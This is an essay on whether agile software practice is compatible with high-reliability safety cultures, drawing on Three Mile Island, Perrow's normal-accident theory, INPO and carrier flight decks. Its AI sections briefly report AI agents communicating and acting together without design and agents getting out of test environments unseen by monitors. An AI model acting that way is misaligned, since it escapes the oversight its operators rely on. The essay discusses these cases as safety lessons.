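# Whether Agile Development Is Compatible with High-Reliability Safety Cultures

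## What agile development and high reliability each require

In agile development, a team builds software in short cycles. It makes a small working version, shows it to the people who will use it, and changes its plans as it learns. High-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than the hazards would suggest. Part of the reason may be their safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that shape how people treat hazards, doubts and bad news.

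Agile development and high-reliability practice grew up in different industries. They now exist within the same organisations, because software runs trains, fighter aircraft and missile batteries, and because the companies building the most capable AI systems work much as other software companies do. Agile teams expect to make mistakes and rely on finding them quickly, whereas high-reliability organisations assume that some mistakes must never happen.

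### Short cycles and cheap mistakes

In February 2001, seventeen software developers met at the Snowbird resort in Utah to discuss what they then called lightweight methods, according to a reference page titled *The Agile Manifesto*. The meeting produced *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001), which ranks people and their interactions above processes and tools, working software above full documentation, customer collaboration above contract negotiation, and responding to change above following a plan. It adds that the lower-ranked items also have value, but the ranking matters for safety work because much of the evidence that a system is safe is in the documents and the plan.

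The twelve companion *Principles behind the Agile Manifesto* are more specific. Teams should deliver working software at intervals of a couple of weeks to a couple of months, preferably the shorter. They should welcome changes to requirements even late in development, measure progress mainly by working software, and regularly review and adjust how they work.

Later practitioners shortened the cycle much further with three similarly named practices. In continuous integration, developers continually merge their changes into one shared version of the code, and automated tests run on each change. According to the FAQ in Continuous Delivery's *Continuous Integration*, a team is really doing this if every engineer pushes code to the main line daily, every change triggers the tests, and the team typically fixes a broken build within ten minutes. Continuous delivery also keeps the software fit for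 release at any moment. Martin Fowler's article *Continuous Delivery* (2013) says a team has achieved this when a business sponsor could ask for the current development version to go live immediately and nobody would panic. In continuous deployment, the team releases every change that passes the automated tests, often many times a day.

Jez Humble, who wrote the standard book on continuous delivery with Dave Farley, explained on the website Continuous Delivery (2010) that a team can keep every build ready for release and still choose to release few of them. To be ready, a build must pass the whole test suite, the team must have demonstrated the new work to customers in an environment close to the real one, and no obstacle may remain between the build and its users. Humble wrote that releasing every good build is usually impossible for embedded products when a software change depends on a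 hardware change. He allowed other reasons for holding back a release, but said they "must be business reasons". That condition suits a web shop, but in a hazardous industry a regulator may have to approve the release, and its reasons for withholding approval are not business ones.

These practices assume that errors are small because each change is small, that they soon show up in tests or users' reactions, that they can be reversed quickly, and that they affect people who can tolerate them. Fowler notes that a smaller change leaves less to go wrong and is easier to fix. InfoQ's *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* lists among practitioners' working rules that every planned feature is an experiment that may be abandoned, and that changing code already in use can be surprisingly cheap. Fowler also describes a retailer that released its new online system first to its own employees,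 then to an invited group of premium customers, then to everyone. In this kind of staged release, a fault in the first stage causes employees some irritation.

Each of these conditions can fail separately. The first is probably the weakest, since a small change to the code can have a very large effect on the world. Release frequency also matters when errors can't be repaired. Suppose, for illustration, that each release carries an independent one-in-100,000 chance of an unrecoverable failure. With two releases a year, the yearly chance is one in 50,000. With fifty a day, or 18,250 a year, it is about one in six. Small releases may well be safer individually, but each would have to be some nine thousand times safer for the yearly risks to be equal. This calculation hardly matters for recoverable errors, because the team can fix each one and learn from it.

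### When the first error may be the last trial

In the mid-1980s, Berkeley researchers led by Todd La Porte noticed that some high-hazard organisations were doing much better than anyone had reason to expect. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, recounts that they found no discussion in the literature of organisations that had to avoid failure entirely because one error would do enough damage to finish the whole industry. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in a 1991 article that in some systems the first serious error may be the last trial. A recollection reprinted in *Organizing for Reliability* describes trial-and-error learning as a basic assumption of organisation theory at the time, so groups that could not learn that way called for an explanation.

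An error can be the "last trial" in two ways. It may destroy the plant, the ship or the people who would have learned from it, or everyone may survive but the public may refuse to let the activity continue. Bourrier emphasises the second. She counts an organisation as high-reliability only if society imposes a norm of failure-free operation on it, and she calls the looser modern usage, which includes any organisation that poses some risk to the public, a corruption of the original meaning. The Berkeley group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organisation.

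The researchers began with three organisations: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric, and the peacetime flight operations of the nuclear carriers *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson*. They added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant later. They chose these organisations for their safety records and observed them at work, but never compared good and bad performers across a sample of hazardous organisations. Their fieldwork is therefore strong evidence of how such organisations operate, but much weaker evidence of which habits make them safe. Charles Perrow, whose theory holds that some technologies will have accidents however good the staff, also accused the researchers of getting too close to their hosts.

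Bourrier suggests that a working day without any incident may not exist, and she describes research on how staff constantly adjust to changing situations to maintain safety. Voluntary reporting of errors is now a standard way of managing risk in these industries. High-reliability organisations therefore learn from mistakes all the time. But they cannot accept large mistakes as a way to learn, and the difficulty is keeping small mistakes from growing into large ones.

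### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist also at Berkeley, was the sharpest opponent of the premise. Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, he was defending his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All" in a letter to *American Scientist*. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the rule that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error, a test he thought the steam engine would never have passed. He argued that people who must know the outcome before they act can do nothing new. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people run them, find the faults and fix them. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors go uncorrected.

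He also argued that a policy meant to prevent accidents could make the remaining ones worse. Proving that no harm will occur is very expensive because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another. Small organisations cannot afford this, so activity becomes concentrated in a few large ones that all work the same way. If something unexpected then happens, it affects all of them at once, and the resources for responding have already been spent on prevention.

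Nine years later, Wildavsky built this into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts anticipation, which tries to prevent harm before it happens, with resilience, which learns from harm and recovers from it. He allowed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but held that resilience is usually the better strategy. Short (1990), in the review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict the change and also know what to do about it. If only one of those holds, he still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because prevention based on poor knowledge may do more harm than good. In a later encyclopaedia article, *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky wrote that anticipation requires knowing what the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether an effective remedy exists. They thought these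 requirements were often impossible to meet.

Wildavsky's two tests for when to guard against a hazard conflict when a dangerous technology is new. In the 1979 letter, he would have society guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came, a test that depends partly on severity. In *Searching for Safety*, the test is how much people know about the hazard. The two tests agree on hazards that people understand well. For a hazard that is new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic, the first test favors guarding against it, while the second implies that nobody knows enough to guard against it well. Katzman's (1988) review of the book does not settle the matter. He recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, and thought a general capacity to respond might be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones.

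Wildavsky argued against adding extra caution where the worst case is terrible. Any proper risk assessment already weighs each outcome by how bad it is, he said, so extra caution only adds the assessor's unstated preferences. This is a fair point, but the assessment has to include the right losses, and one of them is the chance to run further trials. Resilience, as Wildavsky and Wildavsky describe it, draws on a stock of wealth, knowledge and organisational capacity that people can turn to problems nobody foresaw. An accident that wipes out the stock, or closes the industry, leaves nothing to draw on. The Berkeley group therefore had the stronger argument on this point, at least for the systems they chose to study.

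Short further objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but paid little attention to who got which. People who stand to suffer from someone else's errors are unlikely to find the total reassuring. Agile development's assumption that users will tolerate errors is more plausible for the retailer's employees, who were testing their own firm's system, than for people living near a reactor, who have a much weaker claim on its benefits. Short also doubted that people learn about hazards mainly from experience. Many hazards came to light through scientific study and careful monitoring, and better theory might allow people to predict what they would otherwise discover by accident.

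Neither objection justifies "trial without error" as a general rule. Most errors in most systems are survivable, and Wildavsky was right that forbidding them also prevents people from learning from them. An organisation that handles a catastrophic hazard still needs to make many small errors, but it has to make them where they cannot lead to a catastrophe.

### Four things called iteration

Much of the disagreement between agile developers and safety engineers comes from using the word "iteration" for four different activities. The first is revising a design, which means changing the specification, architecture or code before anyone relies on it. Mistakes at this stage lead to rework. The second is repeating tests, which takes time and equipment but doesn't put people at risk unless the test itself is dangerous. The third is releasing changes to users, which puts people at risk who may have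 had no part in the decision. The fourth is revising the procedures for operating the system, such as checklists and rules about who may stop the work.

Agile practice tends to combine the first three. Under Humble's rule, a feature is finished only when it works in live use, and there are no separate phases for testing or deployment. This is good discipline for a website because it stops teams from calling half-finished work done. But it also ties the speed of design to the speed of release, which software does not require.

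Developers can build and test safety-critical software often even if they rarely release it for operation. *What Can Agile Methods Bring to High-Integrity Software Development?* describes Altran UK's work on iFACTS, an air traffic control system that predicts the paths of aircraft over the United Kingdom and helps controllers foresee conflicts. The developers can give the test team a new build several times a day. Before they do, they run static analysis, which examines the code without executing it, and use it to prove properties of the software mathematically. A server rebuilds the entire proof overnight, and a developer with an isolated change can then reproduce it in about fifteen minutes. The customer can have a quick build in about a day, but only to comment on, not to control aircraft. A full build, meant for eventual operation, includes a safety case (a structured argument, backed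 by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its use) and comes perhaps once every six months. The customer's acceptance process can then take months more.

At any time, at least four versions exist: one in operation, one in acceptance, one in development and test, and one still on paper as requirements and formal specification. Design and testing move at a pace similar to a web company's. Release is slow, but this does little to hold developers back because they work on other versions while they wait.

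The Altran engineers reject the idea that a team can always build what it needs today and restructure later. Another of their projects, a high-security system called MULTOS CA, took thirteen iterations instead of the planned seven, and the team kept its formal specification up to date throughout. But the system also needed a bank vault and a metal enclosure to block radio signals, which would have been impractical to add late in the project. The engineers also warn against relying on tests alone, because no practical amount of testing can establish the extreme reliability that safety-critical systems need. Their account is enough to show that the arrangement is workable, but it is a supplier's description of its own methods, without accident figures or a comparison group, and the firm had not yet used all of its ideas together on one project.

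Operating procedures are harder to classify. Agile teams revise theirs at regular intervals, and the staff of high-reliability organisations adjust theirs constantly, so the two traditions look alike in this respect. Yet Bourrier leaves open how to tell adjustments that help safety from those that harm it. A shortcut that has caused no trouble so far looks much like an improvement. A crew can also change a procedure in an afternoon, with no build, test suite or safety case to slow the change.

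The useful questions to ask of the cases are therefore which of the four loops may run fast when a failure could be catastrophic, and what keeps an error in a fast loop from reaching the people who depend on a slow one. Whether a safety-critical organisation can be agile is too coarse a question because it doesn't distinguish between the loops.

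## Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's response

The accident at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was the most serious in US commercial nuclear power. It began with a routine fault, and over half of the reactor's core melted despite licensed operators, written emergency procedures and automatic safety systems. The accident led to an influential theory of why some technologies fail, and to an industry body that some people now urge AI companies to copy.

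### How a stuck valve uncovered the core

The Three Mile Island reactor heated water under high pressure in a closed loop. Steam generators passed the heat to a second loop, whose steam drove the turbine. Just after four in the morning on March 28, 1979, with the plant at 97% power, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the President's Commission, gives the probable trigger as water leaking into the compressed-air system that worked the valves on a water-cleaning unit. The same leak had happened at least twice before, and Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had not corrected it.

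Heat now built up in the reactor loop and the pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that regulates the loop's pressure, opened as designed. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped and stopped fission. Radioactive decay still gave off about 6% of the earlier heat, so the core needed cooling. Three emergency pumps started automatically, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from the steam generators. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier, and investigators never established whether anyone had reopened them. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were shut. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights.

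The crew found and opened those valves after eight minutes. The Commission judged that the delay made no significant difference to the outcome, though it added to the confusion. The relief valve mattered far more. It should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck and stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

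Two minutes in, two large pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor loop. If the crew had left them alone, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience, according to the Commission. But the operators could not see how much water covered the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for a gauge there. The crew relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising. It rose at first because the reactor water was heating up and expanding, and then because the water began to boil and steam bubbles pushed it up into the pressurizer.

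The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because pressure then becomes hard to control. So they shut down one pump, cut the other back to a trickle, and began draining water from the loop. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the loop was now losing 700 gallons a minute through the stuck valve and more than 100 through the drain line, while 50 were going in. The Commission put the total loss over the first 100 minutes at about 32,000 gallons, which implies a lower average rate but is still over a third of the loop's capacity.

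The crew had plenty of warnings. One emergency procedure treated a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a slow leak had kept that pipe near 200°F for some time, so the shift supervisor dismissed the reading. About a hundred alarms sounded within minutes, and one operator later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Shortly after five, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew again followed their training and turned them off. Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22, though the Commission could not determine who had suggested it, and the crew did not turn the emergency pumps back on for nearly another hour. By then, as much as two-thirds of the core had been uncovered.

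Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people living around the plant received about one millirem each on average, compared with about six from a chest X-ray.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow based the theory in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) on what happened in that control room. An encyclopaedia article on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, lists four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four if it had occurred alone. Together they produced a situation nobody had foreseen, and the instruments gave correct but misleading readings.

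Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Shared components, feedback loops and indirect measurements add to it. Tight coupling means that processes follow one another so fast and rigidly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Operators in such a system cannot delay the work or reorder its steps, and they have few substitutes for a part that fails. Perrow charted industries on both properties.

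| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

Only the combination of complexity and tight coupling produces what Perrow called a normal accident, one that arises from the system's own structure, however good the staff. He called these accidents normal because of that origin, though he expected them to be rare. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers can understand a failure, even if they may be unable to contain it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a committee can reverse a bad decision.

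An organisation running such a system faces a dilemma about who should decide. It needs central control because tight coupling leaves no time to debate and only those at the top have a view of the whole. But it also needs local discretion, because the system is complex and only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Three Mile Island shows how central control can go wrong. Others had set the rule against filling the pressurizer in advance, so the operators could apply it in seconds, but it was wrong for their situation. Perrow saw no clear solution short of massive redesign. Where the worst case was bad enough, he wanted society to abandon the technology, cut it back sharply, or rebuild it with simpler interactions and more slack.

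Agile development strongly favors local discretion, which suits work that is complex and loosely coupled, as most software development is. Problems are likely when the product becomes tightly coupled and the team keeps working the same way.

### Where software falls on the chart

A modular web service can fall well within the loosely coupled half. If its search, payment and recommendation modules run separately, one can fail while the others keep working, requests can wait in a queue, and engineers can restore the previous version. But anything the modules share, such as a login system or database, links parts that look independent on a diagram, and a fault there affects all of them at once.

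A large AI training run is harder to classify. It is certainly complex. *Organizational Risks*, a chapter from a 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks, points out that engineers have a well-established theory of reactors, while even the developers of deep learning systems often cannot explain why a design works. The chapter describes an accident at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. During a code cleanup, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. This was about as small as a code change can be, but the model spent the night learning to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. A training run is loosely coupled in principle, since engineers can usually pause it and go back to a saved copy, but in this case nobody was watching to do so.

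A fleet of AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, probably most resembles the nuclear plant. The agents may all run on copies of one model and share its faults, they act faster than people can follow, and each one's output can become another's input. They can also form connections that nobody designed. *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents found a way to communicate and then acted together. Separate permissions, spending limits and pauses for human approval would loosen the coupling, though each would reduce the speed that makes a fleet attractive.

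Agile practices can either limit or increase the harm from a fault. Small changes make a fault easier to trace, and separable modules limit how far it spreads. Staged release restores a delay in the process, and rollback provides a substitute for the version that failed. But an update that installs itself on every machine at once removes both the delay and the substitute. Engineers add this tight coupling on purpose, usually for good reasons such as closing a security hole quickly. Automating the whole path from a developer's keyboard to the user can have the same effect if nothing along the way can stop a bad change.

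### How far to trust the theory

Neither of Perrow's dimensions has a unit of measurement, so people have to judge how much slack a system has, and informed people disagree. *Accidents, Normal* lists air transport, including its traffic control, among the complex and tightly coupled systems, though it adds that separation rules have loosened the coupling somewhat. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) apply Perrow's definitions and conclude that air traffic control is neither complex nor tightly coupled, because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart. They also point out that tight coupling creates complexity, so the two dimensions are not fully independent.

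The theory is also hard to refute. A long safe record does not count against it, because the theory predicts that system accidents will be rare. A disaster with an obvious human cause does not count against it either. The encyclopaedia article excludes Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill from true system accidents because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. If a hazardous system stays safe for decades, a defender can conclude that it was loosely coupled all along. Dulac and colleagues come close to this reasoning when they argue that the good record of air traffic control supports Perrow, although they base their classification on how the system works and not simply on its record.

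Even Three Mile Island can't show that a more careful company would eventually have had an accident, though it does show how small failures can combine. The article concedes that people at all levels of Metropolitan Edison did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. The company had left a recurring leak unrepaired, and the Commission blamed the operators' training for turning a minor event into a dangerous one.

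Perrow's pessimism also depends on what he thought engineers could do. Dulac and colleagues accept that backup equipment adds complexity and can cause accidents, as happened at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they object that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system, separate its parts or add interlocks that prevent dangerous combinations. They can limit harm without foreseeing its cause, just as lifeboats are useful no matter why a ship sinks. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers answered Perrow differently, by pointing to how crews organise their work.

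These objections weaken the theory as a prediction much more than as a guide to design. A light showing the valve's actual position and a gauge for the water over the core would have replaced two misleading signals with direct ones, a change that follows from Perrow's own list of characteristics.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The utilities' response was mainly organisational. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants, on the premise that one more accident anywhere could end the whole industry. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard study of the institute, takes its title from this shared predicament. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that membership is voluntary but that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

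INPO monitors plants' operating data continuously and sends teams, which include staff from other plants, to inspect them. It gives each plant a rating, which it keeps from the public but shares among the industry's chief executives, so a poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of peers. It also circulates lessons from operating experience worldwide. This matters because most of the failures involved in the Three Mile Island accident had already happened once without serious harm. Staff who learn of a near miss at another plant can correct their own procedures before the same event happens there. In agile terms, INPO speeds up the revision of operating procedures across the industry, but reactor design still changes as slowly as before.

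Insurers and the NRC give INPO's advice some weight. Insurers refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. The NRC's rules are compulsory and it controls utilities' licences, so a utility that ignores its peers still has to deal with the agency. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and a former NRC official said the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

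The average US reactor produced less than 60% of its maximum possible output in 1980 and close to 90% in 2000. Camacho also cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so utilities also had a financial reason to listen to INPO.

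It is difficult to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC's long list of changes after the accident includes the institute along with better equipment, new training and staffing rules, regular emergency drills, and at least two resident government inspectors at every plant. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) likewise credits the safety of existing reactors to several causes, including regulators, training, shared information and decades of trial and error. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare against. Output and shutdowns are also only indirect evidence about meltdowns, which are too rare to measure a trend in one country. The institute very probably helped, but there is no evidence that it would work without a strong regulator.

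That may soon change. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to reduce inspections and that Nieh has justified this by citing the industry's own safety culture. Several nuclear start-ups are also hesitating to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one belongs to the institute's programme for suppliers, though others say they may join. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet understand how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

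### Could AI companies copy it?

In an October 2026 Live Science article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj proposes that AI companies follow the nuclear industry's example. Bhardwaj argues that the largest firms increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel forced to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take it as permission. Bhardwaj still considers government regulation essential, but wants the companies to act before an accident leaves them discredited and facing legal consequences.

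Utilities were hostages of one another because each feared that another company's accident would close its own plants, which gave it a reason to police the rest. The AI companies Bhardwaj describes have that fear too, but they are also hostages in a second sense, because each fears falling behind and so has a reason to cut corners when the others do. A club modelled on INPO relies on the fear of a shared shutdown, and would need some way to restrain the fear of falling behind.

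Utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so a plant in Pennsylvania lost nothing by telling one in California about a faulty valve. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers. An inspector from a rival lab would see valuable training methods, and a report on a failed training run could reveal what the company was trying to build. Competition law is another obstacle. *Trump rejects AI giants’ warnings of existential threat* (2026), a report from the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes the White House adviser David Sacks accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Sacks was attacking a call to slow development together, which restricts what companies produce. Sharing reports of safety failures would be much easier to defend because it doesn't restrict production.

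The more serious weakness is that no US agency licenses frontier AI models or can withdraw permission to run one, as the NRC can for a reactor. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced a voluntary accord under which companies promised internal controls, board oversight and outside auditors. Steinbock (2026) objects in the opinion article *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that the accord has no effective means of enforcement, and notes that Trump called it "morally binding". A lab that received a bad rating from its peers could leave the industry group and keep releasing models. Insurers could apply some of the pressure that a regulator would, but only if developers needed cover badly enough to change their practices to get it.

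Newcomers might behave like the nuclear start-ups. Most of these start-ups have never built a reactor, and a company with no plants running has less to lose from another company's accident. AI has many more potential entrants, some outside the United States, and an association of the largest labs would not bind any of them.

The exchange of operating experience could carry over to labs more easily than the ratings or the inspections, despite these differences. Labs could tell one another how an agent got out of a test environment, which monitor missed it and how long the shutdown took, without disclosing how they trained the model. They would still need a reason to report embarrassing cases. Utilities reported theirs partly because the regulator would probably have found out anyway.

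## Aircraft carrier flight decks

In the 1980s, a US Navy aircraft carrier launched and landed jets on one short runway, next to fuel, live bombs and running engines. Many of its deckhands were about twenty years old. Perrow's theory suggested that such an organisation would eventually fail badly. The Berkeley group found carriers that came close to working without serious error, and attributed this to how crews trained, checked one another and shared authority. Hospitals and other employers later tried to copy these practices.

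### What the researchers saw at sea

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported on the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, which they followed under four captains from training off California to the South China Sea. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, quotes an account of their method. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned from the tower how to launch and recover aircraft, and they typed up their notes every few hours. Bourrier adds that the group otherwise published little about how it worked, which makes its observations hard to check. The 1987 article was also addressed to the Navy, which hosted the research, and argued against cutting time at sea to save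 money.

Rochlin and colleagues were most surprised by the turnover, which seemed likely to cause accidents but which they concluded partly helped. About half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so, whereas air traffic control and electricity companies rely on stable, experienced teams. Newcomers had to learn their jobs from someone, so nearly everyone aboard was teaching and learning at once. Young officers questioned the usual way of doing things, and chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists who moved between similar ships, defended it. Procedures had to be robust enough for strangers to follow. However, people often moved on just as they became good at a job, and some improvements were lost when they left.

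Before each deployment the ship went through a "workup", in which the crew spent weeks handling single aircraft and then more weeks handling them in increasing numbers. This resembles a staged release, except that the crew increased the difficulty of the work rather than the number of users. The Navy shortened one ship's workup by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. The researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

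The crew also had several people watch for the same mistake. When a jet lands, its tailhook catches a cable connected to an engine below deck, which sailors must set for the aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can tear out the hook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened as the settings for the four engines were read out, and they reacted almost instantly to anything unusual. By April 1987, when the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing, its crews had made about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft.

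That record is impressive, but zero losses in a million settings is compatible with a true rate of about three in a million. Rochlin and colleagues mention in a note that the Navy did not document errors that someone corrected in time. Nobody could therefore count the mistakes the listeners caught or tell whether the number was rising.

### Who could stop the deck

A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but officers from different units worked out the next day's flying by arguing among themselves, and asked a superior to decide only when they could not agree. On deck, even the lowest-ranking sailors had a duty to suspend flight operations without asking permission if they saw a danger. Superiors might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulated one who was right.

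Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of La Porte and Consolini's 1991 article, describes three ways the same people worked together. In routine periods, they followed rank. When the pace rose, skill counted for more, and a junior specialist could direct a superior. In an emergency, everyone followed a rehearsed response. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma about central and local control, since a crew can have both if everyone knows which applies at the moment.

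The arrangement is fragile. The US submarine *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat after a sonar operator and a control technician failed to question their commander, although their jobs required them to. According to an article in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation newsletter (APSF, 2003), the submarine's culture of reliability broke down within hours.

### Procedures built from old mistakes

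Carrier crews learned in a way that looks very much like agile development. After 1946 the Navy replaced propeller aircraft with jets and straight decks with angled ones, and crews had to relearn launching, landing, fuelling and maintenance. They had no manual for fitting the new equipment into their routines and could practise only at sea. No two ships were quite alike, so crews learned even how to park aircraft on deck by trial and error. One of the researchers tried parking aircraft on a scale model and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push a jet overboard. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written flight procedures "the book of historical errors". The procedures ruled out actions that had ended badly but gave little guidance on how to work well.

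Revising operating procedures was the only one of the four kinds of iteration that the carrier did quickly. Hardware changed slowly, and the Navy kept crude methods that worked, such as logging radar data with grease pencils and setting the arresting gear by hand. The Navy adopted a new method only after some unit had shown and documented an improvement in the field, which is a stricter requirement than passing a test suite.

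Crews could learn by trial and error because they already understood the physical hazards. Everyone aboard knew what a bad landing was, and a crew could see one within seconds. Even so, people had died before the lessons were learned. The Soviet navy was then fitting out its first large carrier, and the researchers expected it to lose lives while learning what American crews already knew.

Some procedures outlive their purpose despite constant revision. *Organizing for Reliability* describes an inspecting officer who asked the purpose of one step in a gun drill. No one knew until a First World War veteran explained that the step dated from when a man had to hold the horses. The book suggests that high-reliability organisations may preserve similar relics.

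### Five habits

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who had worked with the Berkeley group, and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned such findings into advice for managers in their book *Managing the Unexpected*. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) explains the five habits they recommend. "Preoccupation with failure" means looking for weak signs of trouble, learning from near misses and welcoming bad news. "Reluctance to simplify" means not treating a strange event as familiar and harmless, a mistake NASA managers made when foam struck the space shuttle Columbia. "Sensitivity to operations" requires managers to know what is happening in the actual work. "Commitment to resilience" means having the people, spare resources and design to keep going after something breaks. "Deference to expertise" means letting whoever knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

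Each habit has a rough counterpart in agile practice.

| Habit | Agile counterpart | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Automated tests, and blameless reviews that look for causes without punishing honest mistakes | Agile teams let some faults reach users and learn from them; a deck crew must catch the fault before the jet lands |
| Reluctance to simplify | Showing working software to users instead of trusting the specification | A test suite reduces a complicated build to pass or fail |
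| Sensitivity to operations | Monitoring live software | Monitoring covers only what engineers thought to measure |
| Commitment to resilience | Rollback to an earlier version | Nobody can restore a lost aircraft or its pilot |
| Deference to expertise | Teams that organise their own work | Agile teams decide mainly how to build something; a sailor's authority is over an immediate danger, and ends with it |

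A good software team would probably find much of Weick and Sutcliffe's advice familiar. But an agile team can practise all five habits and still use its customers to find faults, because the habits concern how people pay attention and don't limit how much harm an organisation may do while it learns.

*High reliability organizations* notes that Weick and Sutcliffe give little prominence to factors that other researchers stress, including redundancy, thorough training, senior managers who put safety ahead of cost pressure, and a safety executive independent of production. The carriers had a great deal of redundancy and training, both of which are expensive. A company that teaches its managers the five habits in a seminar, but doesn't pay for the weeks of practice or the extra people listening, has copied only the cheaper part of what the researchers saw.

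### Chosen for success

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that the Berkeley group can't show which habits kept organisations safe because it chose to study ones with good records.

Gene Rochlin preferred "reliability-seeking" to the group's label, "high-reliability", which he thought implied that the organisations had met some fixed standard. He wrote that the researchers were not there to improve operations, and the group made no recommendations. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it does little to defend anyone who has since sold their findings as a recipe.

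The group also studied only part of each ship's operations. *Organizing for Reliability* concedes that flight operations are one task among many on a carrier and may not represent the rest, such as navigation and supply. The *Enterprise*, for example, had a spotless record for its arresting gear but ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought an unusually demanding exercise might have been partly responsible.

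Comparisons between similar organisations would be more informative. Bourrier studied several nuclear power plants and found that staff at some often adjusted the rules informally, while staff at others seldom did. She traced the difference to how each plant organised its work. Her study is evidence that organisation affects behaviour, but it does not link that behaviour to accidents.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

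With their strict discipline, backup systems and strong reasons to avoid mistakes, the US nuclear forces seemed to have everything the Berkeley group admired. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to show that these forces had repeatedly come close to disaster. According to a review, the book tests Perrow's theory against the Berkeley group's on several cases, including the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule.

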